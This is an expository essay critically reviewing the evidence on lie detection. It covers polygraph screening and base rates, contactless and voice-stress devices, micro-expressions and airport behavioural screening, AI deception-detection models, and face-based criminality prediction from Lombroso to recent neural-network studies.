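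Grubin summarises these results as an accuracy of 80–90%, but the index is not the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on how strict the examiner is and how many of the people tested are lying. Results also varied greatly between studies. Among tests that wrongly failed about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It also thought the accuracy figures were probably too high. Most laboratory volunteers were students, military trainees and others who had little to lose by failing. In real cases, researchers often don't know who was lying, and many rely on confessions to find out.

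Confessions can make a worthless test look accurate. Suppose half of 200 suspects are guilty, and an examiner tosses a coin for each suspect to decide who fails. About 50 guilty and 50 innocent people fail. He interrogates everyone who failed, and 20 of the guilty ones confess. If researchers later study only the cases that a confession settled, they will find that the coin was right in all 20.

Honts and colleagues complain that critics treat a thought experiment of this kind as evidence. Their own meta-analysis pooled 138 sets of data on the comparison question test and found a correlation of 0.69 between whether people were lying and the test's verdict. If half the people were lying, errors were equally common in both groups and no result was inconclusive, about 85% of verdicts would be correct (2 × 0.845 − 1 = 0.69). The test also did better when the people tested were more motivated,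 which counts against the view that it works only when nothing is at stake. But Honts and colleagues deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard, and pooling more studies cannot correct the problems in those that relied on confessions. One of the three authors works for Converus, a company that sells lie detectors.

Two years earlier, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar had published the critics' own update, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They argue that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the committee's conclusions still stood. They accept that the test does better than chance but say that its error rate is unknown. People who judge whether someone is lying by watching and listening are right only about 54% of the time, so even a rather inaccurate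 polygraph test could improve on a detective's hunch about a particular crime. But a court would need to know the error rate before convicting on the result.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Defense uses most of its polygraph tests to screen staff and applicants rather than to investigate a particular crime. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the department carried out more than 43,000 tests in one year, the large majority of them for screening. Few of the people screened can have been spies, and this low base rate makes screening much harder than investigating a theft.

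Take 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 16%:

10 × 0.80 = 8 spies flagged

9,990 × 0.16 ≈ 1,598 innocent people flagged

8 / (8 + 1,598) = 8/1,606 ≈ 0.5%

About 1 flag in 200 is right. A table in the National Research Council's summary has the same figures, and they are generous to the polygraph, since they assume an accuracy index of 0.90, more than the committee expected of a real screening test. An examiner can protect the innocent by requiring a more extreme score before he fails anyone, but then most of the spies pass. With a base rate of 50%, as when detectives have two suspects and know that one of them did it, the first test gives a very different result:

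| | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 guilty in 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| 10 guilty in 10,000, stricter threshold | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |
| 5,000 guilty in 10,000 | 4,000 of 5,000 | 800 of 5,000 | 83% |

The test is equally accurate in the first and last rows. A guilty person is five times as likely to fail it as an innocent one (80% against 16%), so a failure multiplies the odds of guilt by five. Odds of 1 to 1 become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 200. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, gives nearly the same results, with 208 false alarms for each correct flag when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty and 0.21 when half are. Its first figure is slightly above 200 because its model implies a false positive rate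 closer to 17%.

The test is also less accurate when used for screening. A suspect knows whether he robbed the safe, but an employee asked whether he has ever revealed classified information may wonder whether a careless remark at dinner counts. In several studies that imitated screening, examiners could tell better than chance who was lying but could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. An examiner who follows up the wrong answer may settle for a minor confession and miss the serious offence.

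Doctors use imperfect tests for screening, but they can usually send people who test positive for a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. Repeating it would be of limited help, because a person who failed out of fear will probably be afraid again. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. If agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, and never by itself to action against the employee.

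Confessions give agencies another reason to keep the polygraph. Examiners ask anyone with a suspicious reaction to explain it, and many people volunteer damaging information. Grubin reports that British offenders in areas that used the test made about five times as many new and relevant disclosures as those in areas that did not. Vrij accepts that disclosures rise but sees no effect on reoffending. He adds that other good interview methods produce disclosures too, and that someone who has failed the test may offer a minor confession to satisfy the examiner.

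Confessions can be useful to investigators, but they don't show that the polygraph detects lies, because people could confess merely because they fear it. Its reputation for detecting lies becomes dangerous when a guilty person passes. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied on the United States for years without the polygraph exposing him, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes Lykken's view that passing makes traitors "immune to commonsense suspicions".

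### Sensors at a distance, voices and eyes

Newer devices try to improve on the polygraph by measuring the body without wires or by measuring something else. In *Quest for Truth*, Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues (2008) reviewed many of these devices for the Pentagon. They belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and first asked whether the sensors measured what they were supposed to.

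Often nobody has properly checked that a method measures these signals accurately. One method shines a laser on the neck and detects how the skin moves with each heartbeat. Its developers reported that the results matched those of an electrocardiogram, the standard recording of the heart's electrical activity. But they found each heartbeat in the laser signal by looking just after the electrocardiogram showed one, so the two were bound to agree. The volunteers also lay still with reflectors on their skin, which a suspect at a checkpoint would not do.

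Another team used heat-sensitive cameras to look for increased blood flow around the eyes, and reported correctly classifying 87.2% of 39 people as deceptive or truthful. JASON found that the original data classified about 56% correctly, little better than a coin toss. A filter applied afterwards corrected 13 verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. The researchers had not explained why the data needed that filter. If they chose it because it improved the score, it might not improve accuracy for other people.

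Voice stress analysis did worst. Its sellers say that stress changes tiny vibrations in the voice. In a study of 319 people in jail, researchers asked about recent drug use and checked the answers with drug tests, which gave them much better evidence of who was lying than most polygraph studies have. One system caught 20% of the liars and produced about 5 false accusations for every correct one. The other caught 8% and produced about 14. JASON called such systems "essentially useless" for detecting deception, though people who believe in them may be more honest. *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021) reports the panel's suggestion that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would have the same effect for less money.

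Cameras have improved since 2008, so JASON's doubts about measuring a pulse from a distance may be out of date. Its other main finding does not depend on sensor quality. It found no scientific evidence that anyone could infer a person's future behaviour, including his intentions, from such signals. A more accurate pulse reading would still not show whether a traveller was planning an attack or afraid of missing his flight.

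EyeDetect, a test made by Converus, relies on mental effort rather than fear. A camera follows a person's eyes and pupils while he answers questions on a screen, and an algorithm looks for signs of effort, on the theory that lying is harder than telling the truth. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, gave The Intercept a counterexample. If someone asks what you did exactly a year ago, making up a story is probably easier than remembering. He still thinks effort is at least an alternative to arousal. EyeDetect+, a later version, combines the two, and the company says it is 90% accurate. In 2020 a member of the company's own advisory board said he didn't use EyeDetect, because most of the data came from one laboratory and others had yet to replicate the results.

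Converus also says that its test is less biased because no human examiner conducts it. This is an advantage over the comparison question test, in which an examiner's suspicions might affect the result. But the algorithm cannot distinguish an asylum seeker who is thinking hard because he is lying from one who is thinking hard because he is desperate to give the right answer. Russ Warner, one of the company's managers, answers that if bodily changes had no correlation with lying, nobody could use them to separate liars from truth-tellers. He is right, but critics can accept this and still object that the correlation is too weak or too changeable for the decisions people base on it.

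### Polygraph Next

The Pentagon has wanted a contactless lie detector since at least 2009, when the Army applied to patent a remote polygraph, with a drawing that showed how to hide the equipment in another room (The Intercept, 2015). The current programme, Polygraph Next, belongs to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out background checks for the federal government. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency has asked for $30.3 million over five years, including $6.42 million in 2027. Congress had not approved the request when Stanciuc wrote in September. The plan includes contactless sensors and automated scoring, and the agency wants to detect insider threats as well as vet staff. In 2023 the Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with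 ordinary cameras, and the other's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

Two examiners may score the same chart differently, and automated scoring could solve this problem because a program can score a chart the same way every time. But developers have to train the program on charts labelled as truthful or deceptive, and these come either from mock crimes or from real cases in which somebody had to decide who was lying. Experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review said AI would add uncertainty to a test that was already weak.

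The Pentagon has been using ordinary polygraphs to look for the sources of leaks to the press, and has reportedly tested about 50 officers of the Joint Staff. The test is better suited to investigating a known leak than to general screening, because the examiner can ask about a particular event. Even so, if one of the 50 was the source and the test had the error rates used above, about eight innocent officers would fail, and the guilty one would have a 1 in 5 chance of passing.

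Since then the agency has described its research more narrowly. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, asked it about slides and earlier statements describing tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. The agency replied at the end of September that its current research did not include generative AI, large language models, facial action coding, or analysis of voices or micro-expressions (very brief facial movements). It said it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful. It did not say what had happened to other models in the slides, which were meant to find patterns of deceptive speech.

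Leaving out voice analysis is sensible, given how badly it did in the jail study. But the exclusions do not cover heart rate, breathing or sweating. An honest employee who fears for his job may show changes in all three, whether the sensor is on his chest or hidden in the wall.

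## Do expressions, voice and movement show lying or hostile intent?

A polygraph examiner has sensors, prepared questions and a suspect who has agreed to answer them. An airport officer watching a queue can only observe how people behave, and a program that analyses an interview clip has little more to work with. Many people think this is enough to tell who is lying. *I Told You So!* (2026) reports that people across the world believe liars avoid eye contact, shift about, touch their faces and look nervous. Police officers, teachers and social workers believe this too.

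### How liars behave

Psychologists have spent decades looking for signs of lying, which they call cues to deception. The standard review, which Bella DePaulo and colleagues published in 2003, covered 158 cues in 120 studies. Nearly three-quarters of the cues had no connection with lying, and most of the others had only a weak one. For example, liars were somewhat more tense than honest people and told less convincing stories.

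Unsurprisingly, people are poor at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people judged statements without training or equipment. These judges recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives the average of 54%. They also mistook 39% of truths for lies, so they suspected liars only about 1.2 times as often as honest people (47 ÷ 39), compared with a ratio of 5 for the polygraph test in the screening calculation.

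Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, considered two explanations for why people are poor at detecting lies. People may look for the wrong signs, or lying may produce few reliable signs. A program could learn to ignore averted eyes and use better signs, but only if better signs exist. Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). People are therefore more likely to mistake an honest but awkward speaker for a liar, and a program trained on their judgments would tend to make the same mistake.

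The weak cues may be even weaker than they look. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a sign of lying than one that finds nothing, and small studies sometimes find large effects by luck. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated how these two problems would affect the published record and concluded that they may have greatly inflated many reported effects. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* points out that if journals favour positive findings even slightly, the evidence looks the same as it would if no cue worked. The cues researchers have studied most also have the least support. This doesn't prove that every cue is useless, since a few faint but real ones could leave much the same record, but it gives no reason to trust any particular cue.

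Some researchers object that the reanalyses rely on old data. According to *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, all but four of the studies in DePaulo's review date from 1970 to 1997, when psychologists concentrated on how liars look and sound, and often on lies about feelings. The review includes little of the later research on what people say about events. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often. Even Timothy Levine, a deception researcher who thinks the study of cues has been full of statistical malpractice, considers the number of details probably the best-documented cue. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't support reading faces, because an investigator can count details in a transcript or check them against a phone record.

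A combination of weak cues can appear to detect lying in one set of cases and then fail on new ones. *Cry me a river* (2012) examined televised appeals for the return of a missing relative, some made by people who had murdered that relative. Leanne ten Brinke, one of the researchers, recalls in UBC's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative words such as "maybe" together predicted who was truthful with 90% accuracy. *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, 2025) tested the same cues on new appeals. Some of the cues reappeared, but the combination did no better than chance. With enough cues to choose from, researchers can usually find a set that fits the cases they already have.

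### Micro-expressions

The best-known theory of how a face might reveal a lie comes from Paul Ekman, whose work on basic emotions was discussed earlier. In 1969, as Bond and DePaulo recount, he and Wallace Friesen predicted that deception would show most in the legs and feet, less in the hands and least in the face. Micro-expressions are supposed to be the exception. A person who hides an emotion may show it before suppressing it, but too briefly for an untrained observer to notice. The traditional limit on their length is a fifth of a second, though *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* notes that some researchers now allow half a second.

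Therapists had already noticed micro-expressions in slowed-down recordings of patients. The link with lying grew out of an experiment with nursing students, described in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*. In the honest condition, the students watched a pleasant film and described their reactions truthfully. In the dishonest condition, they watched amputations and severe burns and had to hide their distress while an interviewer asked questions such as "Do you think I believe you?" Untrained observers could not tell the honest students from the dishonest ones, and micro-expressions were proposed as an explanation only afterwards. The design would have made the theory hard to test anyway, because the groups differed in what they saw and how the interviewer treated them. A flash of disgust might come from the film, and a flash of fear from the questioning.

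Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, lists the conditions that must hold for microexpressions to reveal lying. Lying must cause negative emotions, and these must appear on the face in movements that people cannot control. The movements must also be valid signs of deception, occur often enough for someone to notice them, and distinguish liars from honest people. A con man who enjoys lying does not meet the first condition. An honest witness who is ashamed of something else may show the same movements, even though they are not signs of deception in that case.

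Ekman defends his approach by saying that the movements are involuntary. His website calls them "emotional leakage" that exposes a person's true emotions, and he describes them as "one of the most effective nonverbal behaviors to monitor" for dishonesty, according to Salon's *No, you can't really tell if someone is lying from their facial expressions* (2022). He has also warned against mistaking an honest person's fear of being disbelieved for a liar's fear of being caught, which he calls the Othello error. The warning is sensible, but in giving it he concedes that the expression alone cannot show whether someone is lying. Ekman has kept some of his data secret, citing national security, so other researchers cannot check whether his results are better than theirs.

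*Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) reports the most favourable published test, a study of interviews of the kind used at security checkpoints. Expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished liars from truth-tellers, and those lasting up to one second did so best. Expressions of up to 0.3 seconds did not, and neither did the classic micro-expressions of 0.04 to 0.2 seconds, which were very rare. Brief expressions may therefore contain some information, but the result depends on the cut-off, and the researchers want tests with larger samples and other kinds of lie. They called their result the first empirical support for the idea that micro-expressions occur often enough to separate liars from truth-tellers, eleven years after American airport officers began looking for them.

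Ekman's company sells the Micro Expression Training Tool, which teaches people to recognise these expressions. Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a bogus course or no training, then had each person judge five videos. The trained group did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Five videos are too few to measure any one person's skill, so the study could have missed a small benefit. But the tool is used in aviation security training, and the researchers say they know of no study showing that it improves lie detection or screening, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *lie to me* (2019).

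### Airports and borders

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) in 2007. Officers watched people in the queue, gave them points for suspicious behaviour, and took those with high scores aside for questioning and a search. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* reports that the programme used 94 criteria, including micro-expressions, and cost $900 million between 2007 and 2013.

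With a list that long, an officer can usually find something. Suppose each of the 94 signs appears in only 2% of harmless passengers, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless passenger shows none of them is 0.98⁹⁴, or about 15%, so about 85% show at least one. Most of these people fall below the points threshold, but an officer who already distrusts a passenger can keep looking for signs until the points reach it. Critics accused the programme of racial profiling, and The Skeptic concludes that it did lead to racial profiling.

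The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the TSA in 2010 for deploying SPOT before validating it. In 2013 it advised Congress to limit SPOT's funding until the agency could show that the indicators identified threats. Files that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained under freedom of information law include a copy of Bond and DePaulo's review with the TSA's stamp on it, so the agency had the relevant research.

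Replacing the officer with a camera and a program that applies the same criteria to everyone does not solve the profiling problem if those criteria fail to identify liars. The University of Arizona built AVATAR, a kiosk that analysed facial expressions, body language and voice to give each traveller a "credibility score". Its developers founded a company that claims to identify about 85% of liars and truth-tellers correctly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), nobody had independently replicated this result. Burgoon, the critic of micro-expressions, works on the kiosk. She says that such systems cannot directly measure deceit and that anyone who claims to have "a straight-out lie detector is a charlatan". The company's website nevertheless advertised algorithms "scientifically proven to detect deception".

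The European Union's iBorderCtrl project had a €4.5 million grant to make land borders faster and safer. It used technology derived from Manchester Metropolitan University's Silent Talker program and tried it on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. Silent Talker tracks about 40 "channels", from the speed of a blink to the angle of the head, and looks for combinations that the liars in its training data had in common. James O'Shea, one of its developers, told MIT Technology Review that his team had no working model of why these patterns should indicate lying and didn't need one: "We let the AI figure it out." In a 2018 paper, however, the developers assumed that mental effort and pleasure in fooling people drive a liar's movements. Vera Wilde, an academic who campaigned against the project, says O'Shea does have a theory and that it is a bad one.

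The evidence for Silent Talker was thin. Janet Rothwell, who built the early version, says it never exceeded 80% accuracy, failed when people wore glasses, and was trained on interviews about a staged theft under constant lighting. The group's later publications offered little better evidence. The program in the 2018 paper was trained on only 32 people. Even if it had judged 80% of 32 new people correctly, sampling error alone would leave its true accuracy uncertain, between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. Volunteers who pretend to steal $50 from a box are also a poor model for families traveling on visas.

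When the pilot was announced in 2018, the European Commission called it a success story that would help prevent crime and terrorism. After politicians and activists protested, a spokesperson described it as purely a research project. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's ethical and legal assessments. In 2021 the EU's General Court granted him only partial access, accepting that commercial interests could justify keeping some of it secret. He lost an appeal in 2023. Travellers and outside scientists therefore had to judge a publicly funded lie detector mainly from what its developers chose to publish.

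### What current models can do

Deception detectors learn from clips labelled truthful or deceptive. Older programs use features that researchers chose, such as eyebrow movements, gaze direction and vocal pitch. Newer neural networks learn their own features from the frames and sound. The latest systems are multimodal models, which can process video, sound and text together and explain their answers in words.

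In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested several such models on two sets of videos. The first has 121 clips from courtroom trials. Guilty verdicts mostly determine who is labeled deceptive, so a wrongly convicted man who told the truth is labeled a liar. The second has 320 clips of people describing someone they like or dislike, half of them lying on instruction, so the researchers know who lied.

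Without special training, two models given the video scored between 50% and 52% on both sets. After training, one of them reached 58% on the trials and 52% on the instructed lies. A smaller network of an older type scored 82% on the trials from video alone, but only 54% on the instructed lies. Miah and colleagues think that the trials show unrehearsed deception, with real micro-expressions and movements, while people lying on instruction can mask theirs. That is possible, but with 121 clips, some of the same person, a network might also learn to recognise particular speakers, courtrooms or anything else associated with a conviction. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether such networks detect deception or rely on statistical shortcuts.

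The models also process so few video frames that they would usually miss a brief expression. One was trained on video at two frames per second, so an expression lasting 0.2 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one frame (0.2 ÷ 0.5), and one lasting 0.04 seconds has an 8% chance. The recommended setting for another is 16 frames per video. In a half-minute clip, that is about one frame every two seconds, so the 0.2-second expression would appear only about one time in ten. Newer models can process more frames and will probably describe faces better, but whether they detect lies better depends on whether the lies are visible.

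Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, built a model that lists evidence from video, such as micro-expressions, shifts of gaze and tremors in the voice, then reasons about it and gives a verdict. Using 2,320 clips from a game show and two laboratory collections, they trained it first to describe the cues, then to explain how they indicate deception. Finally, they rewarded it for correct verdicts and for evidence resembling the reference descriptions. It beat every general model they compared it with, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 62% on the game show and little better than chance on the other two sets.

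Zhang and colleagues also did what ten Brinke's team did with the television appeals, and tested the method on a new source. They trained the model on two of the collections and tested it on the third:

| | Accuracy in the main test | Accuracy when trained only on the other two collections |
|---|---|---|
| Game show (DOLOS) | 70% | 58% |
| Laboratory (Bag of Lies) | 61% | 56% |
| Laboratory (MU3D) | 61% | 56% |

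The right-hand column averages 57%, better than the rival detectors but only three points above the accuracy Bond and DePaulo found for untrained people. The game-show figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "deceptive" would score 54%, the share of those clips that are deceptive. A border guard or an employer would use the model on people and situations even further from its training data.

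### What a list of cues proves

Zhang and colleagues argue that investigators need to see how a model got from evidence such as gaze and voice to its verdict, so that they can check it. If a model reports that a man's voice shook when he mentioned the car, for example, a detective can replay the recording. Such checks can expose mistakes. One model in *Hidden in Plain Sight* described a woman as calm, with "minimal hand gestures" and few micro-expressions, although human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex hand movements.

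Even when a model lists cues correctly, those cues may not be the reason for its verdict. In the main reasoning tests by Miah and colleagues, the models gave their verdict before their explanation, so the written explanation could not have contributed to the verdict. DeceptionX writes its evidence first, so that evidence could influence the verdict, but the model still has access to the whole clip and may respond to something it doesn't mention. Its staged training raised accuracy on the game show from 66% to 70%. Learning to describe cues may have helped, but the training also rewarded correct verdicts, which could explain the improvement. Editing the clip would be a more direct test. If the model bases its verdict on a tremor, smoothing out the tremor should change the verdict, or at least the model's confidence in it.

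Even a verdict that follows from the cues is worth little unless the cues are diagnostic, meaning that they appear more often when people lie than when they tell the truth. Miah and colleagues give vagueness as an example of a cue that was not diagnostic. In the videos of people describing someone they knew, one model cited vagueness 16 times as a sign of lying, but 11 of those speakers were telling the truth. One speaker had complained about a peer without making clear what the trouble was, as people often do in conversation.

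DeceptionX's scores also suggest that the cues it lists are not strong signs of lying. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely those cues matched the reference descriptions, and the model scored about 80 out of 100 on all three collections. Its verdicts were right only 61% to 70% of the time. If the cues were strong signs of lying, a model that identified them so well should have been right more often. A language model wrote most of the reference descriptions, with people helping to check them, so a high score shows that DeceptionX describes suspicious behaviour much as another model does.

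The user with the interview clip may find a verdict of "deceptive" more persuasive than a bare number if it comes with a list of blinks, glances and a tight jaw. But the list makes the verdict better evidence only if someone has shown that those movements distinguish liars from honest people in similar interviews.

### Why intent is harder still

Investigators can sometimes find out whether someone lied, because a lie is about the past or present. Hostile intent concerns a future act. A suspect may change his mind at the gate, or may only have been fantasising. If officers stop him, they may never learn what he would have done.

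Developers have very few labelled examples for training a detector of terrorist intent. They would need recordings of many people on their way to an attack, and comparable recordings of people on their way to a wedding or a funeral. Attackers are rare, and those who appear on film differ in age, language, plan and state of mind. A programme can count arrests instead, but an arrest for an unpaid fine or drugs doesn't show that the programme detected a plan to blow up an aeroplane. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to build such a detector with its Future Attribute Screening Technology, which looked for criminal tendencies in eye and body movements. An early version measured shifts in posture by having people stand on a Wii Fit balance board, a video-game accessory. The department ended the programme in 2011, and researchers who had worked on classified projects told MIT Technology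 Review that officials could not agree on whether to use micro-expressions.

Experimenters usually get their labels by giving volunteers an intention or telling them to lie about their plans. These volunteers differ from real attackers in nearly everything that might affect their behaviour, including hatred, training and the expectation of death. Even under these artificial conditions, the results have been hard to repeat. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, asked ferry passengers to tell the truth or lie about their travel plans, following an earlier study that had found differences in what the two groups said. The new data favoured there being no difference, although the sample was somewhat smaller than the researchers wanted. Ebben (2019), in a student thesis, *Does It Show When Someone Has Hostile Intentions?*,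 tried to repeat an experiment in which judges became better at spotting hostile intent when deceptive people faced a reminder in their surroundings and a demanding mental task. Neither helped the new judges. Matsumoto and Hwang's checkpoint study remains the best evidence for reading intent from a face, but it measured whether people were lying about a malicious plan. Travellers can lie to an officer for other reasons, such as hiding that they are leaving a spouse, and an attacker whom nobody questions doesn't need to lie.

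Companies that look for fraud can check their results more easily than airports can. Neuro-ID, an American firm, scores online applicants from their mouse movements and keystrokes. In one test with 20,000 applications to a shopping site, fewer than half of those with the worst scores turned out to be fraudulent, and only about 10% of those in a somewhat better range were a fraud risk. The company advises clients to combine the score with other information. It could calculate these rates because fraud often comes to light when the bill goes unpaid. An airport cannot count its mistakes this way, because a passenger who meant no harm and one who gave up his plan after an officer questioned him will both board the plane without incident.

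## What do studies that predict criminality or character from faces measure?

Detectors of hostile intent rely on brief movements, but other researchers try to predict lasting traits from still photographs, such as whether a person is a criminal, is gay, votes conservative or works hard. Some report high accuracy. Critics regard this work as a revival of physiognomy. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, told The Intercept that one such paper was "literal phrenology" (the old practice of reading character from the skull), with machine learning instead of calipers. Criminologists did once use calipers, and better measurements later refuted the theory that the earlier ones had seemed to support.

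### Lombroso and Goring

Cesare Lombroso, a 19th-century Italian doctor, believed that many criminals were born criminals, throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution who could be recognised by signs such as a sloping forehead or a lopsided face. He recalled that he first weighed and measured the skulls of mental patients, then tried the same method on criminals. A 1911 edition of his work, displayed by the National Library of Medicine, contains photographs of the apparatus for measuring convicts.

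In 1889 Lombroso challenged his opponents to a test. A committee would examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and he would retract his theories if the groups proved identical. In *Charles Goring's The English Convict* (1914), his daughter, Gina Lombroso-Ferrero, complains that the committee never did the work, on the pretext that nobody could tell the three classes apart with certainty. That objection was stronger than she allowed, because the committee would have needed a way to identify born criminals that didn't depend on Lombroso's theory.

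English prison doctors later carried out a much larger study, which Charles Goring published in 1913 as *The English Convict*. Goring was a prison medical officer who worked with the statistician Karl Pearson. Driver (1957) reports in *Pioneers in Criminology XIV* that Goring's team recorded 96 traits of more than 3,000 convicts. Goring objected mainly to Lombroso's method, which he said relied on the naked eye to decide what was abnormal. To show how misleading the eye can be, he made one composite from 30 portraits of criminals drawn from imagination and another from 30 photographs of criminals. The two looked very different.

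Goring had little data on people outside prison, so for most traits he compared convicts with one another. If criminals were a physical type, burglars should differ physically from forgers, and men with ten convictions from men with one. Of 37 physical traits, only six had a correlation above 0.15 with the type of crime. The average correlation was 0.107, compared with about 0.075 expected by chance. For a few traits, such as head shape, eye colour and left-handedness, he could also compare convicts with students, schoolboys, German recruits and the Royal Engineers. The only significant difference he found was that convicts had slightly smaller heads than the Engineers. *Head of the Convict*, a newspaper article of the time held by Papers Past, summarised the result as "Crime not revealed in faces".

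Goring did find that convicts, except those guilty of fraud, were shorter and lighter than other men of their class and occupation. He thought that weaker men were easier to catch, and that their sons inherited both their build and their way of life. Lombroso-Ferrero cited this difference and declared that Goring had proved her father right. Goring called small men "defective" and reserved "abnormal" for features like extra fingers, but she considered this distinction a quibble. Her objection had some basis, because Goring did believe in an inborn tendency to crime, which he called the "criminal diathesis". He measured its strength by how often and how long a man had been in prison, so he could not separate a tendency to commit crimes from a tendency to get caught.

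But an average difference in build does not show that a criminal type exists. Lombroso-Ferrero quotes Goring as saying that the smallest, least intelligent and most antisocial of 13 free men would resemble the convicts. She took this as proof that criminals are abnormal. By the same comparison, about 770 of every 10,000 free men would fit the description.

### Wu and Zhang's photographs

Wu and Zhang revived Lombroso's question with much better equipment. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They used a web crawler to gather the 1,126 photographs labelled non-criminal, which showed men in jobs from waiter to professor. The other 730 were labelled criminal. Police forces had published 330 of them as wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture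 to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness. Their best classifier, a neural network, put 89.5% of the men in the right group, compared with the 61% it would have got right by labelling every man non-criminal.

They also looked for the features that best separated the two groups. The "criminals" had more curved upper lips, eyes slightly closer together, and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, writing on Calling Bullshit, point out that a smile straightens the upper lip and pushes the corners of the mouth apart. Companies choose pleasant photographs for their websites, while police forces have no reason to. Bergstrom and West think the program was distinguishing smiling men from unsmiling ones, or one collection of photographs from the other.

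Bergstrom and West offer a second explanation, which would apply even if the photographs were perfectly matched. The labels recorded who had been convicted, and courts may be more willing to convict men with certain faces. They cite research in which juries were more likely to convict unattractive defendants. A program could then learn which faces make a man "convictable".

Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions, though not for faint ones such as looking relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces but did find them somewhat more relaxed, and Wu and Zhang suggested that Western critics might see faces differently. They also pointed out that the program's input did not include clothing, which answers the objection in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* that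 the criminals in the sample pictures wore T-shirts and the others wore suits. The criticism still led them to admit that they had not controlled for social class, and that their accuracy would probably fall if they did.

Wu and Zhang's main defence was to give the same faces random labels and retrain the classifiers. Accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original result could not have come from memorising accidents in a small sample. This is a sound check against that error, but it doesn't rule out the classifiers relying on other differences between the two groups' photographs. If all the criminals had worn black hats and everyone else white ones, a program would score 100% by sorting hats. With random labels, the hats would no longer match the labels and its accuracy would fall to about half, as it did in Wu and Zhang's experiment.

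They also added visible noise to the images to hide any trace of the camera, and the neural network still scored 77%. But a relaxed mouth is still visible through that much noise, so the network could have been responding to expression. In another test they took four casual photographs of each of ten students, and the verdicts were consistent more than 83% of the time. That is worryingly low for a supposed measure of a man's character, which doesn't change between snapshots.

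### Which photograph shows a criminal?

Kevin Bowyer and his co-authors argue in *The Criminality From Face Illusion* that even a perfect set of photographs would not make it possible to predict criminality from faces. They imagine five pictures of one person, taken before he has ever thought of committing a crime, after he has decided to commit one, after he has committed it but not been caught, while he is in prison, and after his release. A developer has to label each picture "criminal" or "non-criminal" before training a model.

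If all five pictures are labelled criminal, the developer is assuming that the man was born with a criminal's face. If the label changes at the second picture, forming a plan must have altered his features. If it changes at the fourth, the court's verdict must have altered them, and somebody has to decide whether his release changed them back. A man who smoked marijuana in an American state could also be a criminal one year and not the next because the state had changed its law, even though his face was the same.

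The argument proves that a face cannot record a legal status. It doesn't quite prove the conclusion Bowyer and his colleagues draw, that a face can carry no information about crime. A defender could coherently say that the program detects a lasting trait, such as impulsiveness, that makes crime more likely. That would justify giving all five photographs the same score. But many impulsive people never break the law, so "criminal" would be the wrong label, and the defender would need evidence about impulsiveness rather than photographs of prisoners.

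The same article examines Hashemi and Hall's *Criminal Tendency Detection from Facial Images* (2020), which reported an even higher accuracy, 97% on 10,000 pictures. All the pictures of "criminals" came from one American collection of police mugshots, and all the others came from five research collections. The mugshots were printed photographs later digitised with a single model of camera, while the other pictures were taken directly of live people. The two groups also had different file formats, and women made up 4% of the "criminals" and 25% of the others. The mugshots showed people who had been arrested, whether or not they had committed a crime.

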